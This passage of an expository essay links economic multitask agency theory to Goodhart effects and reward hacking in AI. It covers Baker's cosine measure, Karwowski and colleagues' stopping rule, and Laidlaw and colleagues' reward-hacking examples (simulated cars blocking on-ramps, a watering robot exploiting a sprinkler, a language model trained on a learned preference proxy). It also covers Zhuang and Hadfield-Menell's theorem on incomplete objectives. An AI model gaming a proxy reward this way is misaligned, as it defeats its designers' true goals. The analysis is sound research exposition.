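t = *a*g.

The bonus controls how much she works, but the test determines how she divides her time. At any positive *a*, she spends two hours on arithmetic for every hour on writing, so the district can't get the opposite mix by paying more or less.

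The joint surplus is *a*(f·g) − ½*a*²|g|². Setting its rate of change to zero gives the best bonus,

*a* = f·g / |g|²,

and a surplus of (f·g)²/(2|g|²). If the district could reward value directly, she would choose t = f, for a surplus of ½|f|². Dividing the first surplus by the second leaves

(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows from the same point. So the best bonus captures a share cos²θ of the best possible surplus. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, credits Baker with proposing the cosine as an index of how well a measure fits the objective, and squares it so that it equals this share.

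In the example, f·g is 4 and both squared lengths are 5, so the cosine and the best bonus are both 0.8. The angle is about 37 degrees.

| Incentive strength *a* | Arithmetic t₁ | Writing t₂ | Value to the district | Cost to the teacher | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |
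| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 | −2 |

The surplus peaks at 1.6, which is 64% of the possible 2.5. At *a* = 2, the district would have done better with a flat salary. The share falls as the angle widens, from 75% at 30 degrees to 50% at 45 and 25% at 60, and at 90 degrees the best bonus is zero.

Omitting a task is the special case in which one entry of g is zero. If the test had only arithmetic questions, so that g = (1, 0), the angle would be about 63 degrees and the best bonus would capture only a fifth of the possible surplus. That bonus would leave her writing lessons unchanged, because in this model the tasks don't compete for her effort.

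The value column in the table never falls, and the same is true for any angle below 90 degrees. A distorted measure therefore can't explain overoptimization by itself. Something must also make the tasks compete.

### Why precision and past correlation can mislead

Noise adds a second loss. With risk aversion r and noise variance σ², as in the last section, the best bonus becomes f·g/(|g|² + rσ²), a result that Budde takes from Feltham and Xie. He shows that the surplus is then the product of the best possible surplus, cos²θ, and a precision factor equal to |g|²/(|g|² + rσ²). A measure can have a high cos²θ and low precision, or the reverse. If a test weights the subjects exactly as the officials do but is so noisy that rσ² = 5, its precision factor is one half and the surplus is 1.25. The arithmetic-only test yields 0.5 even without noise. Precision is how reliably the measure reflects what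 the agent did, regardless of whether she did the right things. Kerr's insurance company could count absences almost without error, but a low count did not mean that an employee worked well.

An official choosing a test would probably check whether past scores correlated with good teaching, but this check can mislead too. Suppose that before any bonus, every teacher splits her extra time evenly between the two subjects, and some put in more time than others. A teacher who spends k hours on each subject produces a value of k + 2k and a score gain of 2k + k. These are equal for every teacher, so value and score gain are perfectly correlated in the district's records. After the bonus is introduced, all the teachers move to the two-to-one mix, and at the best bonus the score gain is 4 while the value is 3.2.

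The correlation could be even more misleading if scores differed between classes mainly because some had better-prepared pupils, who also write better. It could then be close to 1 even if the teacher's effort on the test contributed nothing of value. The correlation would equal cos θ if teachers had varied their effort on each task independently and by similar amounts. Past data are a good guide only if people's behaviour already varied in the ways the bonus will encourage, and before the bonus, people usually had no reason to vary it that way.

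The angle between f and g also needs adjusting when tasks interact in the agent's cost. In one of Budde's examples, the principal values only the first of two tasks, but the measure counts both equally, so the angle is 45 degrees and the share should be one half. He then makes the tasks complements, and the share rises to three quarters. Effort on the second task is no longer wasted because it makes the first one easier, so the principal would want some of it. If we instead make the tasks substitutes of the same strength, the share falls to one quarter.

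Budde concludes that distortion depends on the angle between the efforts the principal would choose and the efforts the measure induces. This is right only if lengths and angles are defined by cost, so that equally costly efforts have equal length. In ordinary Euclidean geometry, the angle in his example would give 0.9 instead of 0.75. His more general lesson, that nobody can judge how distorted a measure is without knowing something about the agent's costs, doesn't depend on the geometry.

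### The angle between two reward functions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain why true performance may first rise and then fall as a program optimizes a proxy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation, or state. Following a policy produces a frequency for each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is the dot product of these frequencies with the rewards for each combination. The frequencies therefore correspond to t, the true reward to f, and the proxy reward to g.

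Karwowski and colleagues define the distance between two rewards as the angle between them, after removing any component that contributes the same amount under every policy. For example, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank, because the frequencies always add up to the same total. An angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Their program has no cost of effort, but the achievable frequencies are confined to a solid with flat faces. Optimization starts from a random policy inside this solid and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees, the true reward also rises, as in the value column above. Eventually the path reaches a face and must turn to follow it. The true reward may then keep rising or begin to fall, and each further face brings another turn at which it may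 fall. It can fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and the perpendicular to the face. A fall is therefore less likely when the rewards are close together, and more likely later in optimization, because the path meets each successive face more squarely.

We can see this in the teacher example by replacing her cost of effort with a limit of three extra hours in total. Starting from zero, she moves along (2, 1) until she is spending two hours on arithmetic and one on writing. The value has then risen to 4 and the score gain to 5. She can now raise the score only by moving time from writing to arithmetic. Moving the whole hour raises the score gain to 6 but lowers the value to 3. The value falls because the limit makes the tasks compete for her time, much as interacting costs do in the Holmström–Milgrom model, and not because the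 measure has become more distorted.

This picture suggests a stopping rule. Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward but is confident that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. At each step, she compares the rate at which the proxy is rising, per unit of distance travelled, with its rate in the open interior. When the ratio drops below sin θ, she stops, because from then on some true reward within θ of the proxy would fall. For the teacher, sin θ is 0.6. The rate drops to 32% of its original value when she reaches the three-hour limit, so the rule stops her there, with the value at its peak on that path. (The published pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem and its corollary are correct.)

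The rule is safe because it is pessimistic. If the officials actually valued an hour of arithmetic at 3 and an hour of writing at 1, but knew only that the angle was at most 37 degrees, the rule would stop the teacher at a value of 7, when continuing would have raised it to 9.

Karwowski and colleagues generated small worlds of up to 512 states, including grids, trees and random networks. For each world, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in varying proportions to make proxies. They then optimized each proxy to different degrees. In 19.3% of cases, the true reward peaked and then fell as optimization increased. The effect therefore doesn't require a contrived example. But the figure is not an estimate of how often the effect happens in practice, because it depends on the mix of worlds and angles the researchers chose, and engineers don't draw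 rewards at random.

The stopping rule prevented every fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of world. The losses were very uneven; in the random networks, the average was about 10% but the median was close to zero. The rule also gives no protection if the designer's bound on the angle is too small, and she may have no good way to set one. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the data used to learn the reward, or from expert judgments of the true reward where she can afford them.

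### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking to exclude rewards that nobody would have considered a reasonable proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. They argue that people choose proxies that look good under some familiar pattern of behaviour, which they call the base policy. They therefore require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

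In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic on a simulated highway. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed, which is sensible given how people drive. The optimized cars block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then flows freely, which raises the average speed, while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps, so the problem did not show up in the correlation between average speed and short commutes under the base policy.

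Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in four other settings. The proxy for a program setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic left out political consequences. The proxy for a program giving insulin to simulated diabetics put too much weight on the price of insulin. A robot watering tomatoes could stand in a sprinkler from which every plant appeared to be watered. A language model was trained on a learned estimate of human preferences, with a larger, more robust estimate serving as the true reward. In all five settings, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the base policy, and optimizing the proxy alone reduced the true reward to well below its starting level.

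| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not trained |

The entries are median true rewards over five training runs, and the last two columns show training on the proxy with a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour and training on the true reward itself. The penalty comes from a theorem. Let ρ be the correlation under the base policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations. Then

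true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)],

where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy's frequencies of states and actions depart from the old ones. The reasoning is fairly simple. One part of the proxy follows the true reward, and the remainder is uncorrelated with it under the base policy. A policy that stays close to familiar behaviour can only exploit the remainder so much, and the square root is the limit. Any proxy gain beyond it must come from the true reward.

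With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the theorem no longer rules out a loss. It also gives no guarantee for policies that do things the base policy never does. Even if the proxy correlated perfectly with true value among teachers who split their time evenly, that would not guarantee anything about a teacher who taught only arithmetic.

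The penalized policies beat the base policy in every setting, and in the traffic and insulin settings they did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. In the pandemic setting they achieved only about a tenth of the available improvement. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the table uses the best penalty strength for each setting, which can't be identified without the true reward. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that their preferred penalties worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

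Neither AI paper cites Baker, or Holmström and Milgrom, but the mathematics is closely related. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of rewards, with their averages subtracted and each entry weighted by how often the base policy encounters it. If ρ is cos θ, then √(1 − ρ²) is sin θ, which appears in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. The three angles differ in their weights. Baker treats all tasks as equally costly, Karwowski and colleagues weight every combination of state and action equally, and Laidlaw and colleagues give no weight to behaviour that hasn't occurred yet. Laidlaw and colleagues' angle can therefore be zero for a proxy that goes badly wrong, so their theorem also needs the divergence term.

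They also disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose the teacher with three extra hours ends up spending them all on arithmetic, for a value of 3. The value peaked at 4 on the path from zero, so Karwowski and colleagues would count its fall to 3 as a Goodhart effect. Laidlaw and colleagues would compare the 3 with the value of what she was doing before. They would count reward hacking if she had been splitting the three hours evenly, for a value of 4.5, but not if she had been putting in no extra hours, because she would then have improved on the base policy. Baker's principal would also subtract what the hours cost her, since he has to pay for them.

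## Tests of the theory on workers, teachers and care providers

A researcher testing whether a bonus reduces effort on an unmeasured task has to measure that task without the agent knowing that anyone can. Workers who expect their boss to notice shoddy work have a reason to take care even when their pay doesn't depend on quality. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, solved this problem by sending secret inspectors into Chinese factories.

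### Faster work and more defects

The experiment ran in nine sessions between 2009 and 2012 at five firms in Fujian province. The 126 workers packed GPS attachments and wall clocks, boxed alarm devices or assembled parts of clocks. Their employers recorded each worker's output, but checked at most 5 percent of it for quality and didn't record who had made the items they checked. The inspectors examined every unit out of the workers' sight and traced each defect to a worker and an hour. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

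A session usually took three days, the first of which was a baseline. On the second day, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for that day's work, while the others received a letter that only thanked them for working hard. On the third day the groups swapped. In one session, where workers had been wedging about 600 clock components an hour, the bonus paid 0.2 yuan for each component beyond 700. Bonuses came to roughly 40 percent of base pay.

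Output was 16 percent higher with the bonus than with the thank-you letter, and quality was worse. Almost all of the response to the bonus came from workers in the three firms that normally paid a flat hourly wage, while the other two firms already paid piece rates.

| Usual pay | Day | Units per hour | Mistakes per 100 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | Baseline | 68 | 1.90 |
| Flat wage | Thank-you letter | 89 | 2.37 |
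| Flat wage | Bonus | 117 | 3.16 |
| Piece rate | Baseline | 568 | 0.13 |
| Piece rate | Thank-you letter | 576 | 0.12 |
| Piece rate | Bonus | 595 | 0.13 |

These are simple averages over sessions with different tasks. Hong and colleagues compare each worker with herself and estimate that, relative to the letter, the bonus raised output by 29 percent among flat-wage workers and 3.7 percent among piece-rate workers.

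Hong and colleagues also report that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72 percent across all workers, although the plain average rose by only a third, from 1.2 to 1.6 percent. The larger figure comes from using the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hours had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a ten-millionth to every rate. On the resulting scale, going from no defects to a rate of 1 percent counts as an increase of 11.5. Such a change in just 6 percent of the hours would have produced about the same estimate, even if nothing else had changed. The researchers say that the result holds with other small constants and with the untransformed rate, so the direction looks sound, but the averages in the table are a better guide to the size of the effect.

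The thank-you letter also raised output, by about 9 percent overall, and the estimates that compare each worker with herself show no increase in defects. Workers could therefore speed up somewhat without making more mistakes, which suggests that they chose to take less care when on the bonus. But they also worked faster on the bonus than after the letter, so the speed itself may have caused some of the defects. The model makes the same prediction under both explanations, because in each one, producing more makes quality harder to supply.

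Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers responded weakly because they were already working close to their limits. To derive this from the model, they have to assume that the marginal cost of effort rises at an increasing rate. With the quadratic cost in the teacher example, a given bonus would change effort by the same amount whatever the worker's previous piece rate. The low defect rates in the piece-rate firms also count slightly against the model, which implies that a piece rate should reduce care. But workers in those firms did different tasks, and pay systems weren't randomly assigned, so comparing the two halves of the table isn't a fair test of this.

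Earlier studies had mostly found weaker trade-offs or none. Hong and colleagues think this is because principals in those studies could see the unrewarded work. In one of the same factories, Hossain and List had paid bonuses for quantity on tasks whose quality the managers could observe, and quality did not fall. Lazear's study of windshield installers found large gains from piece rates, but an installer had to replace a faulty windshield at his own cost. When Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees at an economics journal for prompt reports, they worked faster, and their advice to the editor, who knew their names, was as good as before. Their comments to the papers' authors, who didn't know their names, got slightly shorter. If this explanation is right, leaving a task out of the pay formula does much less damage when the principal can still see how well the agent does it.

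Nursing homes showed a similar shift under a policy that paid no bonus. The Nursing Home Quality Initiative, a mandatory disclosure policy in the United States, made each home's scores on selected quality measures public. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that the reported scores improved while unreported dimensions of quality got worse. Demand became sensitive to the published scores, which gave homes a financial reason to raise them. Lu found no evidence that homes cut the resources they put into quality, which suggests that they redirected effort without reducing the total. In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that nonprofit homes were just as responsive as commercial ones. This evidence comes from a policy change without random assignment, so it is more open to other explanations than the factory results.

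### Teachers whose other work did not suffer

Randomized trials in Kenya and India tested bonuses for teachers, the example Holmström and Milgrom used to introduce their model. Neither trial found the harm critics had feared.

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya. In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity offered prizes to the teachers in 50 of the schools, chosen at random. The prizes ranged from bed linen to a suit and were worth between 21 and 43 percent of a month's salary. Schools won them for high or improved average scores on the district's exams in grades 4 to 8. To discourage schools from letting weak pupils drop out, the charity gave pupils who missed an exam a score of 15 out of 100 in most subjects, less than they could expect from guessing.

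By the second year, schools in the programme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula. About two-thirds of this gain came from more pupils sitting the exams. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, but the dropout rate didn't change, so teachers had persuaded enrolled pupils to turn up for the exams. The rest came from marks, which rose by about 0.14 standard deviations.

The charity also set its own exams, which didn't affect the prizes. In the second year, most of their questions were fill-in-the-blank, whereas the district's exams were nearly all multiple choice. Pupils in the programme did no better on the charity's exams; the estimated effect was −0.02 standard deviations. Their teachers held more exam preparation sessions but were no more likely to set homework or to come to school, where about a fifth of teachers were absent on a typical day. Three-quarters of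 the teachers interviewed claimed to have set more homework, but their pupils' answers didn't support this.

The prizes improved exam technique and increased exam attendance. They did no visible harm to anything else, though Glewwe and colleagues note that one might have expected some if narrow and broad teaching had competed for the same effort. A likely reason is that preparation sessions took place in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays, so teachers could add them by giving up free time, without changing their lessons. But the evidence is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on the charity's exams runs from about −0.14 to +0.11 standard deviations, which includes a loss as large as the gain on the district's exams.

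Teacher bonuses had better results in India. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) tested them in a representative sample of 300 rural government schools in Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus for her own pupils' progress in mathematics and language. In another 100, the bonus depended on the whole school's progress, and the remaining 100 were a comparison group. The average bonus was about 3 percent of a year's salary. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 standard deviations ahead of the comparison group in mathematics and 0.17 ahead in language. They were also 0.11 ahead in science and 0.18 ahead in social studies, although their teachers earned no bonus for either subject.

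Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both new questions and ones repeated from earlier tests, and on both mechanical questions and ones designed to test concepts, so drilling on old papers doesn't explain these gains.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman give two reasons to expect a bonus to work well in India. First, teachers who do little without a bonus have little work to cut back that the bonus doesn't reward, as in the earlier example of an agent with low baseline effort. A previous national study had found a quarter of teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. Second, exams are so central to Indian schooling that preparing for them may not differ much from the best teaching available. The bonus didn't improve attendance, but teachers who were present taught more, and more effectively.

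Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that the bonus schools had almost no remaining advantage in science or social studies once they allowed for each pupil's unexpected progress in mathematics and language. They conclude that teachers did nothing different in the unrewarded subjects, and that pupils who had learned to read better also learned more science. If they are right, effort on one task produced two valuable results, and the gains in science don't prove that the tasks were complements in the teachers' costs.

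One of the four remaining effects, for science in the second year, was slightly negative at −0.05 standard deviations, which could mean that teachers put a little less effort into science lessons. This evidence is weak because the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. The whole calculation also adjusts for progress that the bonus itself caused, so random assignment no longer protects it from bias.

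### Raising the measure without doing the work

Cheating occurred in both trials. Teachers at one Kenyan school colluded with the exam monitors, and the charity disqualified the school for that year. Andhra Pradesh had two cases, both in the second year. There were few cases, but the organizers were watching closely.

Cheating appears to have been more common under some ordinary school policies. Glewwe and colleagues cite an estimate by Jacob and Levitt that 4 to 5 percent of elementary school teachers in Chicago helped pupils cheat, and that cheating grew after the city attached high stakes to its tests. They also cite Figlio and Winicki, who found that school districts in Virginia served higher-calorie lunches on test days. Holmström and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test.

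Unlike effort substitution, manipulation can happen even when the agent neglects none of her other work. In the terms of Baker's model, it is an activity that raises the score but has no value to the principal. An agent will do it whenever the bonus outweighs the trouble and the risk. Giving pupils a bigger lunch to raise their scores takes no time from lessons, but spending a week coaching them to guess does. Holmström and Milgrom allow for such activities in their general model and give the manipulation of accounts as an example. The line between manipulation and honest effort isn't always clear. The Kenyan teachers who brought more pupils to the exam did what the formula rewarded, but not what the charity had hoped the formula would achieve.

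A nursing home's score can improve because its residents change, its reporting changes or it gives better care on the day of an inspection. In testimony to the US Senate, Lu (2023) distinguished homes that choose patients who will improve their scores from homes that neglect aspects of care that aren't reported. Some scores are based on data that the homes report themselves. *Under pressure (2019)* found little sign that insufficient or ineffective hiring explained a lack of improvement in the industry. It called false reporting a "strong possibility" but had no direct evidence of it.

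Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, studied how American nursing homes behave around their central quality inspection. The homes brought in more and better-qualified staff, admitted fewer people and temporarily discharged more residents. Nearly all of these changes ended as soon as the inspection did. Residents did get more staff time, so the response was partly real effort, but that effort was concentrated around the inspection. The ratings therefore probably overstate the normal quality of care. Chen and Dillender found that they still predicted which homes were better, so a measure can become a poor guide to absolute quality and remain useful for ranking.

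### The contracts that principals choose

The model also predicts that principals will weaken the rewards for the rest of a job when part of it is hard to measure. Holmström and Milgrom's main evidence comes from research on sales forces in the electronics industry, by Anderson and by Anderson and Schmittlein. These studies found that manufacturers tended to employ their own salespeople when some aspects of selling were hard to measure, and otherwise relied more on independent representatives, who are typically paid by commission and may also sell other firms' products. Holmström and Milgrom argue that a firm shouldn't let salespeople whose work it measures poorly spend time earning commissions elsewhere, so it employs them directly and restricts their other work.

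The pattern fits the multitask model but doesn't distinguish it very well from the older one-task theory, in which a noisier measure also calls for a weaker incentive. A sharper test would be whether firms pay low commissions even when they can count sales perfectly but can't judge other work, such as advice to customers. The firms being compared also differ in many other ways.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-task Principal–Agent Model* (2004) compared two kinds of contract in the laboratory, where researchers can offer both to similar people. Agents worked on two tasks, but principals could write a contract on only one. Principals could offer a piece rate for that task or announce a bonus for good work in general, which they were free not to pay. Almost all agents on the piece rate concentrated on the rewarded task and disregarded the other. Agents promised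 a bonus worked hard at both, and many principals then paid it. Most principals came to prefer offering the bonus.

Holmström and Milgrom would predict the agents' behaviour under the piece rate, but not the success of the promise, because a purely selfish principal would keep the money and a selfish agent would expect this. Fehr and Schmidt attribute the promise's success to a concern for fairness. The promise could work only because these principals saw both efforts, even though they could put only one in a contract. It would therefore have been less useful to managers in Fujian who didn't know who had made the faulty clocks.

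### Could any result refute the model?

In the model, unrewarded effort can fall if the tasks are substitutes, rise if they are complements, or stay the same if their costs are independent or the agent had no unrewarded work to cut. A trial that measures only whether the unrewarded outcome fell is therefore better described as measuring how the tasks interact than as testing the theory. The measurement is also indirect, because researchers mostly observe results rather than effort, and the Indian science scores show that results can improve with no extra effort.

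The extreme version of the model, in which any bonus ends all unrewarded work, is easier to refute. It does not literally describe Kenyan teachers, who kept setting as much homework as before.

The general model still rules out a drop in measured performance when the rate of pay rises, whatever the agent's costs, as long as the pay doesn't change her tastes. Measured performance rose in the factories and in both school trials, which is consistent with the model.

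A more demanding prediction concerns two separate bonuses. For small changes, the formula for the teacher's efforts implies that

Δt₂/Δ*a*₁ = Δt₁/Δ*a*₂ = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the rates for the two tasks. Whatever a one-dollar bonus for test practice does to other teaching, a one-dollar bonus for other teaching must do to test practice. In the worked example with γ = 0.5, each would cut the other task by 0.67 units. A researcher who could measure both tasks might offer some workers a bonus for quantity and others a bonus for quality, then compare the two cross-effects. If quantity pay made workers careless but quality pay made them faster, no cost function of this kind could explain it. Neither the Fujian experiment nor the two school trials rewarded the tasks separately in this way.

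Predictions made in advance from other evidence also give the theory some support when they prove correct. An existing survey of teacher absence gave Muralidharan and Sundararaman a reason to expect little harm to unrewarded subjects. If scores in those subjects had fallen sharply, that would have been evidence against their version of the model.

### How far the losses went

The losses were modest where the data show their size. Flat-wage workers in Fujian made 3.2 mistakes per hundred opportunities with the bonus, compared with 2.4 after the thank-you letter, and output net of defects still rose. Hong and colleagues didn't set out to study whether the firms gained, which depends on how much the bonus and each faulty alarm cost them.

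None of these field studies reports an unmeasured outcome driven to an extreme. In Fehr and Schmidt's experiment, agents on piece rates came closest by disregarding the second task, but the experimenters had set the cost of each level of effort and the minimum. Factory workers get tired, have habits and may take some pride in making a clock that works, all of which may limit how far they shift their effort toward what is measured.

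The field incentives were also limited in size or duration. The factory bonus was generous but lasted a day, while the bonus for Indian teachers lasted two years but was a small part of their income. Incentives might do more damage if they were much larger, or if people had many years to discover what the measure misses, but we can't estimate how much from these trials. The trials could also detect harm only in outcomes that were recorded. Both school trials included extra exams to look for such harm, but neither exam tested whether the children had become less curious.

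## Incomplete objectives: when optimization drives unmeasured attributes to extremes

The computer scientist Stuart Russell expects machines to go further than the workers and teachers in those trials. He wrote in an online discussion that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad, as it was for King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth's philosophical paper on simplified measures of value, quotes the remark as the intuition behind a formal argument.

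Leaving a variable out of an objective does not by itself cause an optimizer to change it. A program that plans a school's timetable to raise test scores will not repaint the walls, but it may well close the debating club to free up hours for test practice. Russell's remark therefore needs an account of how the variables compete, which *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) provides.

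### A world with limited resources

In this model, L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), describe the state of the world, and a person values each of them. Her true objective is a function U(s) that rises whenever any attribute rises. She can't change the world herself, so she has to work through a robot, which stands for any AI system.

Resources are limited, so some states are out of reach. A state is feasible only if

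C(s) ≤ 0,

where C also rises with every attribute, because more of anything uses up resources. (In the earlier sections C was the teacher's cost of effort. Here it only marks the limit of what is possible, and nobody bears it.) Each attribute also has a floor, bᵢ, below which it cannot go. U and C are both continuous, meaning that they never jump.

The person can't write down everything she cares about, so she gives the robot a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The proxy increases with each attribute it includes. The robot then moves the world gradually from its initial state through other feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box, except that they assume complete optimization. This means the proxy eventually gets arbitrarily close to its upper limit over the feasible states, or grows without bound if there is no limit.

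### Why unmeasured attributes end at their floors

Their Theorem 1 states that if the world settles down to some final state s\*, every unmeasured attribute is at its floor there.

To prove this, suppose some unmeasured attribute k is above its floor at s\*. The robot could lower k by a small amount ε. This frees some resources because C rises with every attribute, and since C is continuous, the robot can use them to raise a measured attribute j by some small amount δ without exceeding the limit. The proxy ignores k and rises with j, so the new state has a higher proxy value than s\*. This contradicts complete optimization, under which s\* has the highest proxy value of any feasible state. Therefore k must be at its floor.

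The proof does not depend on the size of δ, so the robot will give up any amount of an unmeasured attribute for any gain in a measured one. In the school example, it would close the debating club to raise the average score by a hundredth of a point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result "not surprising" and add that the final state may not even be bad. One of Neth's examples shows why. Two attributes, x and y, are constrained by x + y ≤ 5, and the true objective is x + 2y. A robot that maximizes y alone pushes x to its floor, but a robot with the complete objective would do the same, because each unit moved from x to y raises the true objective by 1. Maximizing y alone does harm only if further exchanges start to lower the true objective before x reaches its floor.

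### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which they always do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization u-costly if the true objective ends up at or below the number u as the proxy approaches its highest value. In words, the theorem is that every incomplete proxy can be as costly as we like, provided that the unmeasured attributes can fall far enough, if and only if changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. In symbols, the set

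{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact for every u if and only if the following holds: for every u, every continuous and increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every unmeasured attribute k, there is a number m such that optimization is u-costly whenever b_k < m.

A set is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity. The set in the theorem contains the states that are feasible with the available resources and worth at least u to the person. The floors don't restrict this set, and enter the theorem only through the requirement that b_k be low enough.

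The proof that compactness leads to loss extends the previous argument. For any value of u, however low, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact when the floor on k is ignored, so the proxy reaches a maximum somewhere in it. From there, the robot can again lower k slightly and raise j slightly, as long as the floor on k leaves room. The proxy then exceeds its maximum among the states worth at least u, so the new state must be worth less than u. A robot whose proxy converges to its highest feasible value must therefore leave the states worth at least u for good. Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that whenever compactness fails, there is an incomplete proxy and a path on which the true objective keeps returning to some acceptable level.

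Compactness is hard to check directly, so they offer a more practical test based on what they call sensitivity. The sensitivity of attribute i is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

or the extra value from a little more of the attribute, divided by the extra resources it takes. It is the value of the last unit of resources spent on i. According to Proposition 1, compactness holds if

1. each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute increases, and eventually tends to zero;
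2. U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute;
3. one more unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed minimum of resources.

If the robot keeps moving resources from an unmeasured attribute to a measured one, the first condition implies that each unit adds less value to the measured attribute than the one before, with the gains approaching zero. Each unit taken from the unmeasured attribute destroys at least as much value as the one before. Past some point, every further unit moved causes a net loss of at least a fixed amount, so the total loss grows without limit. The second condition ensures that how strongly value responds to an attribute depends only on that attribute's level, so a gain in one attribute can't offset the loss by changing the importance of another.

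The familiar assumption of diminishing sensitivity holds if people care less about an attribute the more of it they have, or if each further improvement takes more resources than the last.

### A worked example

Let s₁ be the tested skills of the pupils in the school and s₂ their untested skills, each measured relative to an ordinary level that we call zero. The timetable program has a fixed number of hours, so s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0. The district's true objective is

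U = −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂),

which treats a shortage of either kind of skill as increasingly serious. (The values are all negative because the function has a ceiling at zero.) The sensitivities are e^(−s₁) and e^(−s₂), so the example meets all three conditions of Proposition 1.

The proxy is s₁. The program starts with tested skills at −1 and untested skills at 1, and wastes no hours along the way.

| Tested skills s₁ | Untested skills s₂ | Sensitivity of s₁ | Sensitivity of s₂ | True objective U |
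|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.37 | −3.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.37 | 2.72 | −3.09 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.05 | 20.1 | −20.1 |
| 5 | −5 | 0.007 | 148 | −148 |

At first the program does what the district wants, because the pupils start out short of tested skills. The true objective peaks at the point where the two sensitivities are equal. Beyond it, each unit of tested skill is worth less than the untested skill it replaces, but the proxy keeps rising at the same rate. The district could not tell from the scores that the peak had passed.

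The final loss depends entirely on the floor for s₂. If untested skills can't fall below −1, the program stops at the third row, where the district is as well off as when it started. If the floor is higher but still low enough for the program to help at first, such as −0.5, the district ends up better off. For U to fall to −100, the floor must be about −4.6 or lower, and −4.6 is the number m in Theorem 2 for u = −100. The untested skills of real pupils presumably can't fall much below those of a child who never went to school, so Theorem 2 does not imply that test preparation would do unlimited damage.

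If the true objective is instead U = s₁ + s₂ and everything else stays the same, U is 0 in every row of the table, because each unit of untested skill lost is matched by an equally valuable unit of tested skill gained. The sensitivities stay at 1, and the set of states with U ≥ −1 is a strip that runs to infinity in both directions, so it is not compact. Theorem 1 still holds and untested skills still end at their floor, but the district is no worse off.

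Optimizing an incomplete proxy can do more harm than this even when utility is linear. If U = s₁ + 2s₂, the program loses value from its first move, and with a floor of −5 it ends with U at −5. Compactness fails here as well, but this means only that at least one incomplete proxy (in this case s₂) avoids unlimited loss. The others may still be bad. Curvature in the constraint can have the same effect as curvature in the objective. In Neth's main example, value is x + y, but the feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of x uses twice the resources of the one before, which is enough for compactness. With a floor of −10 on y, a robot that maximizes x reaches a value of about −5.7, compared with a best possible value of 6.6.

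### How far the theorem reaches

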